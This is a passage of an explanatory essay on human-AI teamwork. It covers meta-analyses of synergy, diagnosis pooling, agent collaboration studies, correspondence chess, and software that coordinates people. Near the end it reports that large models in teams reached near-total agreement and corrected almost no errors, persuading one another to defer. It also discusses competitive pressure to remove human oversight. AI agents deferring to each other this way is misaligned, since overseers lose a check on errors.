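A person who keeps up with her AI systems and catches many of their errors may still get worse results than the best system working alone. Researchers have often made this comparison for one person with one AI, occasionally for larger groups, and hardly ever for a relay.

### The 2024 meta-analysis

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024) is a meta-analysis, meaning it combines the results of many experiments into an average. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone searched three databases for studies published between January 2020 and June 2023. To qualify, an experiment had to report how well the person, the AI and the team each performed. Of the 5,126 papers they found, 74 qualified. These contained 106 experiments and 370 *effect sizes*, each a measured difference between a team and a baseline.

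The experiments used different units, such as accuracy and quality ratings, so Vaccaro and colleagues converted the results to *Hedges' g*:

g = J × (team's average − baseline's average) / S

S is the standard deviation, which measures how much individual scores vary. J corrects for small samples tending to exaggerate differences, and is about 0.98 with 20 people in each of two groups. The baseline is the person alone when measuring augmentation, and the better of the person alone and the AI alone when measuring synergy.

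The imaginary team described earlier scored 77 per cent, against 70 for the person and 80 for the AI. If the standard deviation is 12 points and the samples are large, g is about 0.58 for augmentation and −0.25 for synergy. If the standard deviation were 6 points, both figures would double, so g can't be read as percentage points.

That imaginary team turns out to be fairly typical. On average, real teams did better than the person alone, with a g of 0.64 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74), and worse than their better member:

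| Results included | Synergy (g) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creation tasks | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| Person better than AI alone | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| AI better than person alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

People chose from a fixed set of options in decision tasks and produced something open-ended, such as a text or an image, in creation tasks. The gain on creation tasks comes from only 34 effect sizes, so it could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant.

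The average for augmentation may be too high, because Vaccaro and colleagues found signs that studies in which the team beat the person were more likely to get published. They found no such signs for synergy. The average for synergy may be slightly too low, because the team is compared with whichever of the person and the AI scored higher in the experiment, and sometimes that one was just lucky. This effect matters most when the person and the AI are nearly equal.

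#### One loss and one gain

Two tasks from a single study show that a human-AI team's score relative to its best member depends heavily on whether the person or the AI is better alone. Both tasks used the same interface, the same pool of participants and an AI that was right 73 per cent of the time.

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
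| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

On the reviews, the AI's help raised people's accuracy by 14 points, but the team was still 4 points less accurate than the AI alone. On the birds, the team was 9 points more accurate than the person alone and 17 points more accurate than the AI alone.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. A rough calculation supports this, again assuming that the person and the AI make mistakes independently. Exactly one of them would be right on about 48 per cent of the reviews, and to reach its score the team must have picked the right answer in about 60 per cent of those cases. Always following the AI would have given the right answer in 69 per cent of them. For the birds, exactly one would be right on about 36 per cent of the images, and the team must have picked correctly in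 about 86 per cent of those. The true figures depend on how far the mistakes overlapped. Some participants also saw a description of how accurate the AI was on that type of case, which may have helped them choose.

#### What the average covers

The average is a poor guide to how any particular team will perform, because about 98 per cent of the variation between results reflected real differences between the experiments rather than sampling error. It is also a poor guide to relays, because more than 95 per cent of the systems used the advice layout, in which a person receives an AI's input and then makes the final decision. Only three experiments gave the person and the AI separate sub-tasks in advance. Their average synergy was 0.22, with a confidence interval from −0.42 to 0.87, so these teams could have done much worse or much better than their better member.

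Vaccaro and colleagues also left out tasks that the person or the AI could not do alone, like the chemist's solvent search. Their analysis therefore covers the teams that are easiest to replace with one of their members, and teams whose members depend on each other might do better.

Another limit is that most experiments measured average performance. A hospital may reasonably accept a slightly lower average if its doctors prevent a few disastrous errors. In MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*, Malone said companies would be wrong to conclude that they should give up on human-AI teams.

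### Replies and newer systems

One objection was that participants often couldn't learn when to trust the AI. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed all 74 papers and found that most of the studies never told participants whether their answers were right. There was tentative evidence of higher synergy in the studies that gave feedback, but those studies may have differed from the others in other ways. Feedback also doesn't always help, as Vinas and colleagues' experiment with physicians showed.

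The loss does not seem to have disappeared as AI improved. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that Vaccaro and colleagues found no overall effect in either direction when they looked only at studies from 2022 and 2023. But Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis with experiments on generative AI only, almost none of which were in the first analysis. Teams again did better than people alone (g = 0.53, confidence interval 0.45 to 0.61) and worse than their better member (g = −0.35, −0.52 to −0.18).

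The two results are much less certain than they appear when presented together. The augmentation figure comes from 1,955 effect sizes in 420 papers, but the synergy figure comes from only 171 effect sizes because few researchers tested the AI alone. Excluding eight unusual experiments out of 54 reduces the loss to −0.20. The intervals for 2024 and 2026 also overlap, so there is no good evidence that the loss has grown.

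Better AI has not removed the loss, which is unsurprising because a better AI raises the score the team has to beat. By the break-even condition for checking, a person who keeps overruling the AI as often as before also does more harm as it improves.

The most relevant finding for relays in the newer analysis is that teams in which the person and the AI handled different parts of the task had higher augmentation and synergy than other teams. The earlier analysis had too few such teams for this comparison. Having higher synergy than other teams does not mean that they beat their better member. The p-value for synergy was 0.031, uncorrected for the number of comparisons, and Vaccaro and colleagues call these results exploratory. Teams that divided the work may also have had more suitable tasks.

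AI agents did nearly all the work of the 2026 analysis, from searching for papers to extracting the numbers. The researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage. An AI from a different company agreed with 90 per cent of the decisions on abstracts and 83 per cent of those on full papers. It found no errors in the means, standard deviations or sample sizes extracted from the 30 papers it checked. These checks were small, and two AI systems can make the same mistake.

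### Pooling diagnoses from doctors and several models

A team can also combine answers by formula, so nobody has to decide whom to trust. Zöller, Berger and colleagues tested this in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (2025), using 2,133 written medical cases and 40,762 diagnoses that physicians had submitted to an online platform. They gave the same cases to five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and asked each model for the five most likely diagnoses.

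Software first matched different names for the same disease. Each diagnosis on a physician's or model's list then got a score of w/r, where r is its rank on that list and w is a weight that reflects how accurate the source had been on other cases. All physicians shared one weight, while each model had its own. The group's answer was the diagnosis with the highest total score.

Suppose a physician with a weight of 1 lists pneumonia first and a blood clot second, and a model with a weight of 1.2 lists a blood clot first and heart failure second. The blood clot gets 0.5 + 1.2 = 1.7 points, pneumonia gets 1 and heart failure gets 0.6, so the group answers "blood clot".

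The five models together did better than 85 per cent of the physicians. Adding a single physician still improved every model's results, though the best model improved least. Mixed groups outperformed groups made up only of physicians or only of models.

The reason is that people and models fail on different cases. The models left the right diagnosis off their lists in 34 to 54 per cent of cases, depending on the model. An individual physician had listed it in 30 to 38 per cent of those cases, and a group of five physicians in 55 to 65 per cent. When a physician and a model were both wrong, they seldom gave the same wrong answer, so points were spread across the wrong answers but added up for the right one. Two models were more likely to share an error, so consulting a second and third language model may help less than expected.

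This is real synergy, though in favourable conditions. The platform's editors may have preferred instructive cases to very common or very rare ones, and Zöller and colleagues regard the gains as an upper limit on what clinics could expect. The models date from 2023 and early 2024, and physicians would have less to add to a stronger model.

In the study, a formula rather than a person combined the physicians' diagnoses with the models' answers. The physicians had diagnosed the cases without seeing a model's answer, so they could not copy its errors or wrongly dismiss what it got right. In the 2024 trial of physicians with access to GPT-4, the physicians combined the answers themselves and scored far below the model alone. The two studies used different cases and scoring, so they don't prove that a formula combines answers better than a person, but they suggest that a lack of knowledge was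 not what held the teams in the trial back. A person who relays answers between AI systems could likewise record her own judgement before seeing a system's answer, then let a fixed rule combine the two.

### People and agents in a shared workspace

In *Collaborating with AI Agents*, Ju and Aral (2025) studied teams in which the AI could act on the work directly. They randomly assigned 2,234 Americans to work with another person or with an agent built on GPT-4o. Each pair had 40 minutes to make advertisements for a think tank's annual report. The agent could chat, write and edit text, and choose or generate images, but it couldn't submit an advertisement. Participants learned only afterwards whether their partner was an AI.

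The participants made 11,024 advertisements. Those with an AI partner made 50 per cent more per person than those with a human partner, but a human pair, with two people working, still made about a third more in total than a person with an AI agent. On a seven-point scale, independent raters scored the human-AI pairs' text 0.32 points higher than the human pairs' and their images 0.14 points lower. The human-AI pairs' texts were also more alike. Ju and Aral then ran 2,000 of the advertisements on the social network X, where they received about five million views and the two kinds of team did about equally well.

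When their partner was an agent, people sent 56 per cent more messages and made 73 per cent fewer direct edits, so they spent more of their effort giving instructions. Those who delegated more got better text but not better images. That pattern is consistent with people handing over the right part of the job, but the experiment did not assign how much each person delegated, so other differences between them may explain it.

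These figures show what happens when an agent replaces a colleague. They don't measure augmentation or synergy, because no person or agent worked alone. *The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment on product development and likewise concludes that generative AI changes both how expertise appears within a team and how well the team performs.

### Does the order matter?

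A team with three or more members has to decide whose answers to combine first. Ferrario (2026) analyses this choice mathematically in *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*. He assumes that every member answers the same cases and that the team merges two answers at a time until one is left.

Suppose two programs rate a compound's toxicity at 20 and 40, and a chemist rates it at 90. If she averages the programs' ratings first, then averages the result with her own, she gets 30, then 60. If she starts with the second program's rating and her own, then adds the first program's, she gets 65, then 42.5. The order matters because the last rating added always gets half the weight. With five ratings merged one after another, the first would count for only a sixteenth of the final result.

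Ferrario proves that a team using weighted averages can combine ratings in any grouping and get the same result, as long as it adjusts the weights. To give all three ratings equal influence, the chemist can average the two programs' ratings first and then give that average two thirds of the weight. The result is 50, and it would also be 50 if she averaged a different pair first and adjusted the weights to match. Order is therefore a problem mainly when people combine answers by habit, without adjusting the weights.

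#### A stricter test of synergy

Ferrario also proposes a harder test than the usual one. A member's *loss* on a case is the penalty for its error there. The usual test compares the team with the member whose average loss is lowest:

usual gain = lowest average loss of any member − team's average loss

The stricter test takes the best answer available on each case before averaging:

strict gain = average of the lowest loss on each case − team's average loss

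Suppose a program has losses of 0 and 4 on two compounds, and the chemist has losses of 4 and 0. Each averages 2. A team with a loss of 1 on each compound has a usual gain of 1, but its strict gain is −1 because the better member on each compound had a loss of 0.

Under the strict test, a team that only chooses among its members' answers can never show a gain, because the best answer it can choose only equals the benchmark. To do better, it has to produce an answer that no member gave, which is possible with numerical estimates. If the true value is 50 and two members estimate 44 and 58, their average of 51 is closer than either estimate.

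Beating the better member is harder when the estimates are probabilities of a yes-or-no outcome. If two sources put the chance that a compound is toxic at 60 and 80 per cent, any figure in between is worse than 80 if the compound is toxic and worse than 60 if it is not. Ferrario shows that, for many standard measures of loss, no rule that stays between the two inputs can pass the strict test. If the two sources had independent evidence and the chance of toxicity was 50 per cent beforehand, the correct combined figure would be about 86 per cent, which is higher than either input. If they relied on the same evidence, as the radiologists and the AI in Agarwal's experiment did, 86 per cent would be too high.

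Ferrario recommends the strict test for high-stakes work such as medical diagnosis, where a good average can hide cases in which the team ignored a member who had the right answer. The test is less suitable for deciding whether to use a team at all. Nobody knows in advance which member will be right on each case, and a team that chooses well can be far better than any single member that could realistically replace it. The deferral rule and the freestyle chess teams' choices between engines both depend on gains from choosing well.

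The analysis doesn't cover a true relay, because it treats every member's answer as fixed before the answers are combined. In the solvent search, the language model's second list depends on what the chemist tells it about the first.

### The missing comparison

A limited search found no experiment that replaces only the human relay with a program and keeps the AI systems the same, though some may exist. Several experiments come close to this design.

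*Choose Your Agent* (2026) had 243 people play bargaining games in groups of three with help from a language model that was better than people at these games. The model either made suggestions that the person could change or ignore (as an Advisor or a Coach) or bargained on the person's behalf (as a Delegate). Only access to the Delegate significantly raised the group's total gains, yet 44 per cent of participants preferred the Advisor and 19 per cent the Delegate. The model's proposals created more value than the participants' own in every condition, but people with an Advisor or a Coach often altered or rejected them. This is evidence that people can reduce the value of a model's good output when they decide how to use it. However, the study involved one model, not two, and people had little to add to a model this strong.

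By contrast, *HAS-Bench* (2026) tested the same GPT-4.1 agent with different amounts of human participation and found that participation helped. On research tasks, the agent's success rate on the first attempt rose from 13.3 per cent without a person to 66.7 per cent with one. At the highest level of participation, though, the user supplied prepared information at a fixed point. A program could also have done this, so the gain may have come from the information rather than from having a person deliver it.

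*The Harness Effect* (2026) uses the right study design but includes no people. It ran the same 22 tasks on the same six models with two orchestration programs, so any systematic difference in results came from the software around the models. One of the programs belongs to the company Writer, which also made one of the six models.

A full experiment would add people to that structure and separate the different things they contribute. For the solvent search, it could compare five arrangements:

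| What links the two programs | What the comparison shows |
|---|---|
| Nothing; the language model never receives a toxicity result | Whether linking them helps at all |
| A program that passes on complete results | What an automatic link achieves |
| A program that also passes on notes the chemist wrote beforehand | What her recorded knowledge adds |
| A chemist who copies results without changing them | What delay and copying errors cost |
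| A chemist who selects, restates and checks | What her judgement adds during the work |

*AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (2026) used similar conditions to study a different kind of go-between, the mediator. Some disputes had a human mediator, some had an AI mediator and some had none.

Researchers would have to assign chemists and searches to the arrangements at random, use the same versions of both programs throughout, and test the final solvents in a laboratory. They should run the comparison once with equal rounds and once with equal time, because a program could complete hundreds of rounds while a chemist reads one result. They could also plant a few errors among the results, then count how many errors the chemists catch and how many correct results they wrongly change.

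Participants would also need the same description of the programs in every arrangement, because what people believe about a teammate can evidently change how well they work with it. In *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* (2025), teams with a supposed AI member did worse than all-human teams, even though a human expert secretly controlled the "AI".

The experiment would need about 300 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.23, the size of the average loss in the 2024 meta-analysis. *When Should We Orchestrate Multiple Agents?* (2025) compared people who chose for themselves whether to pass a question to a human or an AI with people who received a program's recommendation. It had only 20 people in each group, so it could reliably detect only a difference of about 0.9 or more. Having each chemist work under several arrangements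 would reduce the number of people needed, but the chemists would carry what they learned in one arrangement into the next.

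## When software takes over the link

Chess offers an uncontrolled version of the missing comparison. Players have kept teaming up with engines since the freestyle tournaments ended in 2008, while the engines have improved. These teams' results give some idea of how much a person still adds.

### Chess after 2008

In the first human-plus-computer chess games, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. By the early 2000s, according to Gwern's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, players left most of the play to their programs and won by choosing well among the programs' suggestions. From about 2007, human mistakes, some as trivial as a slip of the mouse, decided more and more games. Human-plus-computer teams, known as centaurs, could still win the freestyle events of those years by making fewer such mistakes than their rivals.

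The best place to look for a human contribution since then is correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and the international federation, the ICCF, allows engines. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, Jon Edwards, an American who won the ICCF's 32nd world championship, describes two of his earlier wins. In one, an opening book recommended castling, as did engines because it left White a pawn up, but the resulting endgame was a draw. Edwards found a rook move that led to a different endgame, which he won. In the other, from 2017, his new move seemed at first to lose a piece, and only a deeper search showed its strength. In both games, Edwards used the computer to check ideas he had decided were worth examining.

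Edwards writes that engines based on neural networks then closed most of these gaps within about two years. In the 32nd championship, he manoeuvred for 37 moves to make Sergey Osipov advance one pawn. Forcing the next advance would have taken more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, which is enough for a draw, so he tried something else, but the game was still drawn after 119 moves. In *USA's Jon Edwards Wins the ICCF World Championship* (2023), Edwards still calls his recent play "human inspired and directed" and says that engines fall short at long-term planning when the pawns are locked.

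The results are less encouraging:

| Event | Draws | Decisive games |
|---|---|---|
| 32nd world championship | 119 | 17 |
| 33rd world championship, started in 2022 | 126 | 0 |
| 2024 Candidates | 136 | 1 |

The first row comes from Slashdot's *Why Correspondence Chess Is Still Popular Among Elite Players* (2022) and the others from a post in the Lichess forum thread *ELO rating*. Even the 17 decisive games may be weak evidence of skill. Sceptics in the LessWrong discussion *Do humans still provide value in correspondence chess* point out that Edwards took the title without outplaying anyone. He won one game because his opponent entered the wrong move and another because his opponent withdrew. If every player met every other once, there were 17 players, and that one withdrawal could account for up to 16 of the 17 decisive games. In *correspondence chess in the age of NNUE*, another strong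 player, braindied, reports winning about a quarter of more than 500 games, but only two since 2017, one of them through a clerical error.

People may still add something despite so many draws, because when both sides have a very strong engine, a small human contribution may never be enough to turn a draw into a win. Some players say that an engine alone would still score slightly under 50% against the best correspondence players. One commenter on LessWrong suggests testing this by playing Edwards and his equipment against a plain engine operated by a novice. Until someone runs that test, it is fair to conclude that the person's contribution has become too small to decide top-level games.

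The federation has tried to reduce draws. A participant in the forum thread *ICCF tries to value draws* describes a trial event in which games start from set openings, as they do in engine tournaments. This might produce more wins, but it would remove much of the opening preparation that players describe as their main contribution.

Choosing between chess engines had already become less valuable as they all improved, and software has taken over that job too. Marginal Revolution quotes an account of a program that builds on DeepMind's AlphaZero and combines up to ten systems, each trained for a different strategy. When one approach gets stuck, the program switches to another. It played better than AlphaZero alone and did better on puzzles that ordinary chess programs misjudge. The differences between engines still had some value, but the program could use them without a person's help.

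The tournament results don't show which players only consulted their engines and which were true relays between them.

### Three periods and a budget

Other fields may follow the same path as chess, which some writers on AI strategy divide into three periods. In the *human period*, people are much better than AI. In the *cyborg period*, teams of people and AI beat either alone. In the *AI period*, AI alone is much better than people and about as good as a team. A field may pass through the cyborg period quickly, skip it or never leave it.

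Fields may change at different times, and the order matters. If AI took over AI research before it could do much to help governments and companies coordinate, new systems might arrive faster than people could agree on how to handle them. The timing can also differ within one team. A program might become better than any team at proposing solvents while the chemist is still needed to judge which ones suit the workshop.

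An AI can do better alone than in a team with a person, even though the person can always accept its answer. By the break-even condition for checking, a person who checks a very accurate AI makes the results worse unless she almost never overrules a correct answer.

One proposed way to tell the periods apart is to ask how best to spend a fixed budget, say $1,000, on a project. In the human period, the best plan is to spend it all on people. In the cyborg period, it is to spend some on people and some on AI, and this would remain true if the price of either changed tenfold. In the AI period, it is to spend everything on AI, because moving even one dollar to people would make the result worse.

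This test is harder to pass than the test for synergy, because the money that would have paid for the person is spent on more computing time for the AI. Suppose a program scores 80 points with $100 of computing time. Spending another $50 on a person raises the team's score to 84, a synergy of 4 points. If $50 of extra computing time would have raised the program's score to 86, hiring the person was a mistake, even though the team scored higher than either member alone.

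The test is hard to apply to real cases. Someone has to decide where a project begins and ends, and whether to count the time of the people who say what they want from it. In top correspondence chess, neither more of the player's time nor a bigger computer would change many results, so the test can hardly distinguish the last two periods.

### Whether competition removes the person

Gwern argues that competition will push people out even where they would rather stay in charge. The essay contrasts *tool AIs*, which only answer questions, with *agent AIs*, which act. Some people have proposed tool AIs as a safe design, since a program that only gives advice can't carry out a harmful plan. A person who relays messages between components makes them work much like tools, because one component's output doesn't affect the others until she passes it on.

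Part of the argument is economic and relies on Amdahl's law. If a person accounts for half the delay in a trading system, even infinitely fast software can only double its speed. A rival without that person will be quicker, and may win with software that is worse in other respects. Meanwhile, the people who remain lose their skills and may start adding more errors than they remove. Gwern concedes that with few people involved, as at the trading firm Knight Capital, it can be hard for anyone to find out what has gone wrong before the losses mount.

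The rest of the argument is that agents will also be more intelligent. A system that can choose which data to collect, which examples to study and how long to work on a problem can learn more from the same resources. An agent can also do anything a tool can, by limiting itself to giving answers, so in principle it never has to do worse than a tool. This assumes that the agent has had enough experience to learn when acting doesn't help.

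Critics have replied that a language model gets nearly all its ability from learning to predict a fixed body of text, and that training it to act adds little. This was a reasonable description of GPT-3.5, but it has become less convincing as developers train models more heavily to carry out tasks.

Software's speed advantage over people matters much less in some kinds of work than in others. In the LessWrong discussion, one participant notes that automated traders react in under 10 milliseconds, while a person needs about 250. Another answers that deciding 100 times faster helps little when choosing whom to hire or how to design a mass-produced item, because nobody will know for a long time whether the decision was good. Better decisions are very valuable in those cases, and AI has few past examples of them to learn from.

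Programs can also fall anywhere between only advising and being free to do anything. Trading systems, for example, act without asking anyone, but within tight limits. So even if competition removes people from every handover, the limits that people set can stay in place.

Despite these replies, the economic argument still largely holds for relays. A company that spends a year testing a solvent loses little by giving the chemist an afternoon to think about the shortlist, but it loses far more if hundreds of results wait for her to copy them. The pressure to use software is therefore greatest for carrying and translating. Legal duties to involve a person mostly concern final decisions, so they do little to protect those jobs.

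### How software makes the handovers

To replace the chemist's copying, her employer has to connect the language model to the toxicity predictor. The *Model Context Protocol* (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, provides a common format for such connections. A small program in front of the predictor describes what the predictor does and what input it needs. The language model then writes a request in that format, and the software around the model runs the predictor and returns the score as text. *Agent2Agent* (A2A), which Google released in 2025, connects whole agents in a similar way. An agent publishes a list of its skills, and other agents can send it tasks and collect the results.

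An orchestrator assigns the work, which neither protocol does. It can be a fixed script or a model that selects each step. A script might send every candidate to the predictor and return every score. A model could also detect a pattern in the scores and change the direction of the search, which is closer to the chemist's job. The models that both found and formalised proofs of Erdős problems show that such a process can sometimes succeed without a person carrying the results.

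Tomašev and colleagues expect the pace of change to depend on the cost of connecting agents. Networks of agents will remain sparse if the cost stays high, but if common standards bring it close to zero, they may grow faster than anyone can build safeguards. They add that a better orchestrator could suddenly make a network much more capable, even if none of its agents improved.

### How automated links fail

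A connecting program doesn't mistype the name of a compound, but its handovers can fail in ways that are just as hard to notice. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) deliberately interfered with messages between AI agents, for example by losing, delaying or corrupting them, in more than 29,000 runs across 100 tasks. Of the 15,882 faults that took effect, the task failed in 80.2 per cent of cases.

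Of the failures with complete records, 20.7 per cent were silent, meaning that nothing immediately signalled a problem. When the fault had removed part of a message's content, the share was 76.2 per cent. The rest of such a message still reads normally, so the next agent carries on. The chemist caused the same problem when she left out the warning about a third compound.

When messages were faulty, teams in a flat layout completed 53.0 per cent of tasks, compared with 3.3 per cent for teams in a chain and 3.2 per cent for those in a hierarchy. Nearly all of this advantage came when one agent handed its evidence to another that checked it or made the decision. In the flat layout, the second agent could often get the evidence another way. Switching to that layout rescued between 19.3 and 27.0 per cent of failed runs, while switching to a different language model rescued at most 4.5 per cent.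 Because the researchers introduced the faults, the figures measure how well teams cope with faulty messages, not how often such messages occur.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of agent team, using the same tools and equal computing budgets. Its best-known result is that errors grew 17.2-fold when agents worked independently and 4.4-fold when a central agent coordinated and checked the others. These figures are estimates, based on the agents' logs, of the extra work that coordination failures caused. The teams' failure rate on tasks was only about 1.1 to 1.3 times that of a single agent.

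Whether a team helped at all depended on the task:

| Task | Single agent | Centralised team | Independent agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | about 55% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | 28.2% | 17.0% |

Financial analysis divides into parts that agents can research at the same time. In Minecraft, by contrast, a single agent could make an item in three steps by looking up the recipe, moving the materials and crafting. A centralised team gave one agent the recipe, another the inventory and a third the crafting, although only the third agent's work was necessary. Across all the tasks, adding agents tended to hurt performance once a single agent succeeded more than about 45 per cent of the time. The best replacement for a human relay is therefore sometimes one agent that can do the whole job.

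Kim and colleagues found that a central agent helps to contain errors, whereas Zhou and colleagues found that a hierarchy survives faults as badly as a chain. These results are compatible because a coordinator can reject a worker's wrong answer but can't pass on evidence that never arrived. A coordinator's own errors also spread furthest. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) reports that an error planted in the central agent of a team built with LangGraph, a software framework, caused system-wide failure every time, while a worker's error spreads only if the central agent adopts it. *From Local Errors to System Failures* (2026) derives formulas in which the spread depends on the team's layout, where the error starts and whose output counts as the final answer. A human relay has the same central position. She can stop one component's error from reaching the others, but if she misreads a result, every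 later step builds on her mistake.

Better models may not solve this. The 2026 position paper *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* reports that large models working together reached near-total agreement and corrected almost no errors, while small models stayed more independent. It suggests that larger models give more persuasive reasons, which makes the others more likely to defer. If this holds generally, a team could become worse at catching errors even as its individual models improve.

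Enforced rules seem to help. *RELIC* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied teams of eight coding agents that shared one body of code. A typical problem is that one agent changes how part of the program works while another keeps building on the old version. The researchers let the agents propose rules, such as compulsory review of these changes, and built the approved rules into the software that ran the team. Teams with enforced rules fully delivered 19.76 per cent of the required features, compared with 14.06 per cent for similar teams without them, but processed about 70 per cent more text.

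Having software enforce the rules improved the agents' work. When new agents took over without the old team's rules, their work met 25.4 per cent of the requirements tested. This rose to 34.6 per cent when they could read the rules, and to 41.2 per cent when the software also enforced them. Even with enforcement, the teams in the main experiment left about four fifths of the features incomplete.

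None of these experiments put a person in the software's place, so they can't show whether people or programs make the more reliable link.

### How much people still do at AI companies

AI companies have strong reasons to automate the link and get access to new models first, so their figures are a useful sign of how far this automation has gone. Help Net Security reported in September 2026 that over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks OpenAI's agents completed successfully still needed human intervention. In the same month, Anthropic reported that its model Claude had "led" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 per cent in February.

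Both companies were measuring themselves, and Anthropic used its own models to rate the work. The work that Claude led still had human supervision. OpenAI's figure covers only successful tasks and so omits those that failed despite a person's help. An intervention might be anything from a one-line correction to taking over the job. Neither company counted how often someone carried a result from one AI system to another. The figures suggest that people were still heavily involved in the summer of 2026, but Anthropic's figure was rising so fast that it may soon be out of date.

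### When software directs the people

Software can also take over the coordination and leave the narrow jobs to people. Tomašev and colleagues describe a group of agents that hires people for expert or physical tasks. They would still count such a group as a general AI, in a weaker sense, if the agents alone set the objectives and coordinated the work. In their view, the classification depends on how much of the work people do and how much say they have in it.

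In *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs*, Sparrow and Henschke (2023) call such a team a *minotaur*, after the mythical monster with a bull's head and a man's body. They expect armies to use many of them because AI has advanced faster than robotics, which makes decisions easier to automate than physical work. Software can already combine images from drones and satellites to identify and rank targets, but machines still struggle to cross mud or load a gun.

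They find the same pattern in civilian work. In Amazon's warehouses, software assigns goods to storage locations and directs workers to the items they need to fetch. Since goods have no fixed place, the workers couldn't find them without the software. Long-haul truck drivers increasingly follow routes that an algorithm assigns, while sensors report on their driving.

A person's formal authority may not show whether the person or the machine directs the team. One American air-defence gun can find and destroy incoming rockets by itself, but military doctrine requires a person to authorise each engagement. Paul Scharre, who coined the term "centaur warfighting", treats the gun and its operator as a model of a centaur. Sparrow and Henschke suspect that the pair is a minotaur, because the operator is unlikely to contradict the machine.

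That suspicion rests on research into automation bias, which doesn't show that people always defer to the system. The intensive-care physicians stopped most of the unsafe recommendations they saw. But they had the patient's chart and their own idea of the right dose, whereas a soldier may have only a few seconds and far less information than the system.

Sparrow and Henschke think the moral case for minotaurs is strong because these teams may win battles and save soldiers' lives. The main objection is that a machine that sends people to their deaths treats them as mere tools and holds arbitrary power over them. They reply that human commanders may do the same. They still feel something is wrong with giving machines this authority, and expect the law to hold a human further up the chain of command responsible. They also acknowledge that the contrast between minotaurs and centaurs is too sharp,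 because an AI squad leader could itself answer to a human officer.

People in these teams can usually see their own instruction but not the reasons for it, and refusing is often possible but costly:

| Person | What they can see | What limits refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Warehouse worker | The next item and where it is | Can't find goods without the software |
| Truck driver | The assigned route and deliveries | Sensors record deviations, and penalties may be automatic |
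| Soldier with an AI headset | A person or object marked as a threat | Ignoring a system that is usually right puts others in danger |
| Expert hired by AI agents | One narrow question | The agents can ask someone else |

The soldier's position is the hardest. A system that draws on many sensors may detect a threat she can't see, so it can be sensible for her to follow its advice even when she disagrees. The advice can then have the force of an order, even though nobody has given one.

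The expert has a different problem, because a harmful project can consist of tasks that each look harmless. If an orchestrator ran the solvent search, the chemist's only task might be to confirm that a structure was drawn correctly, or to mix two samples. She could refuse, but she could not tell what the compound was for. Her employer could give her back some control by showing her the purpose of each task and the full record of the search, and by letting her stop the whole process as well as her own part.
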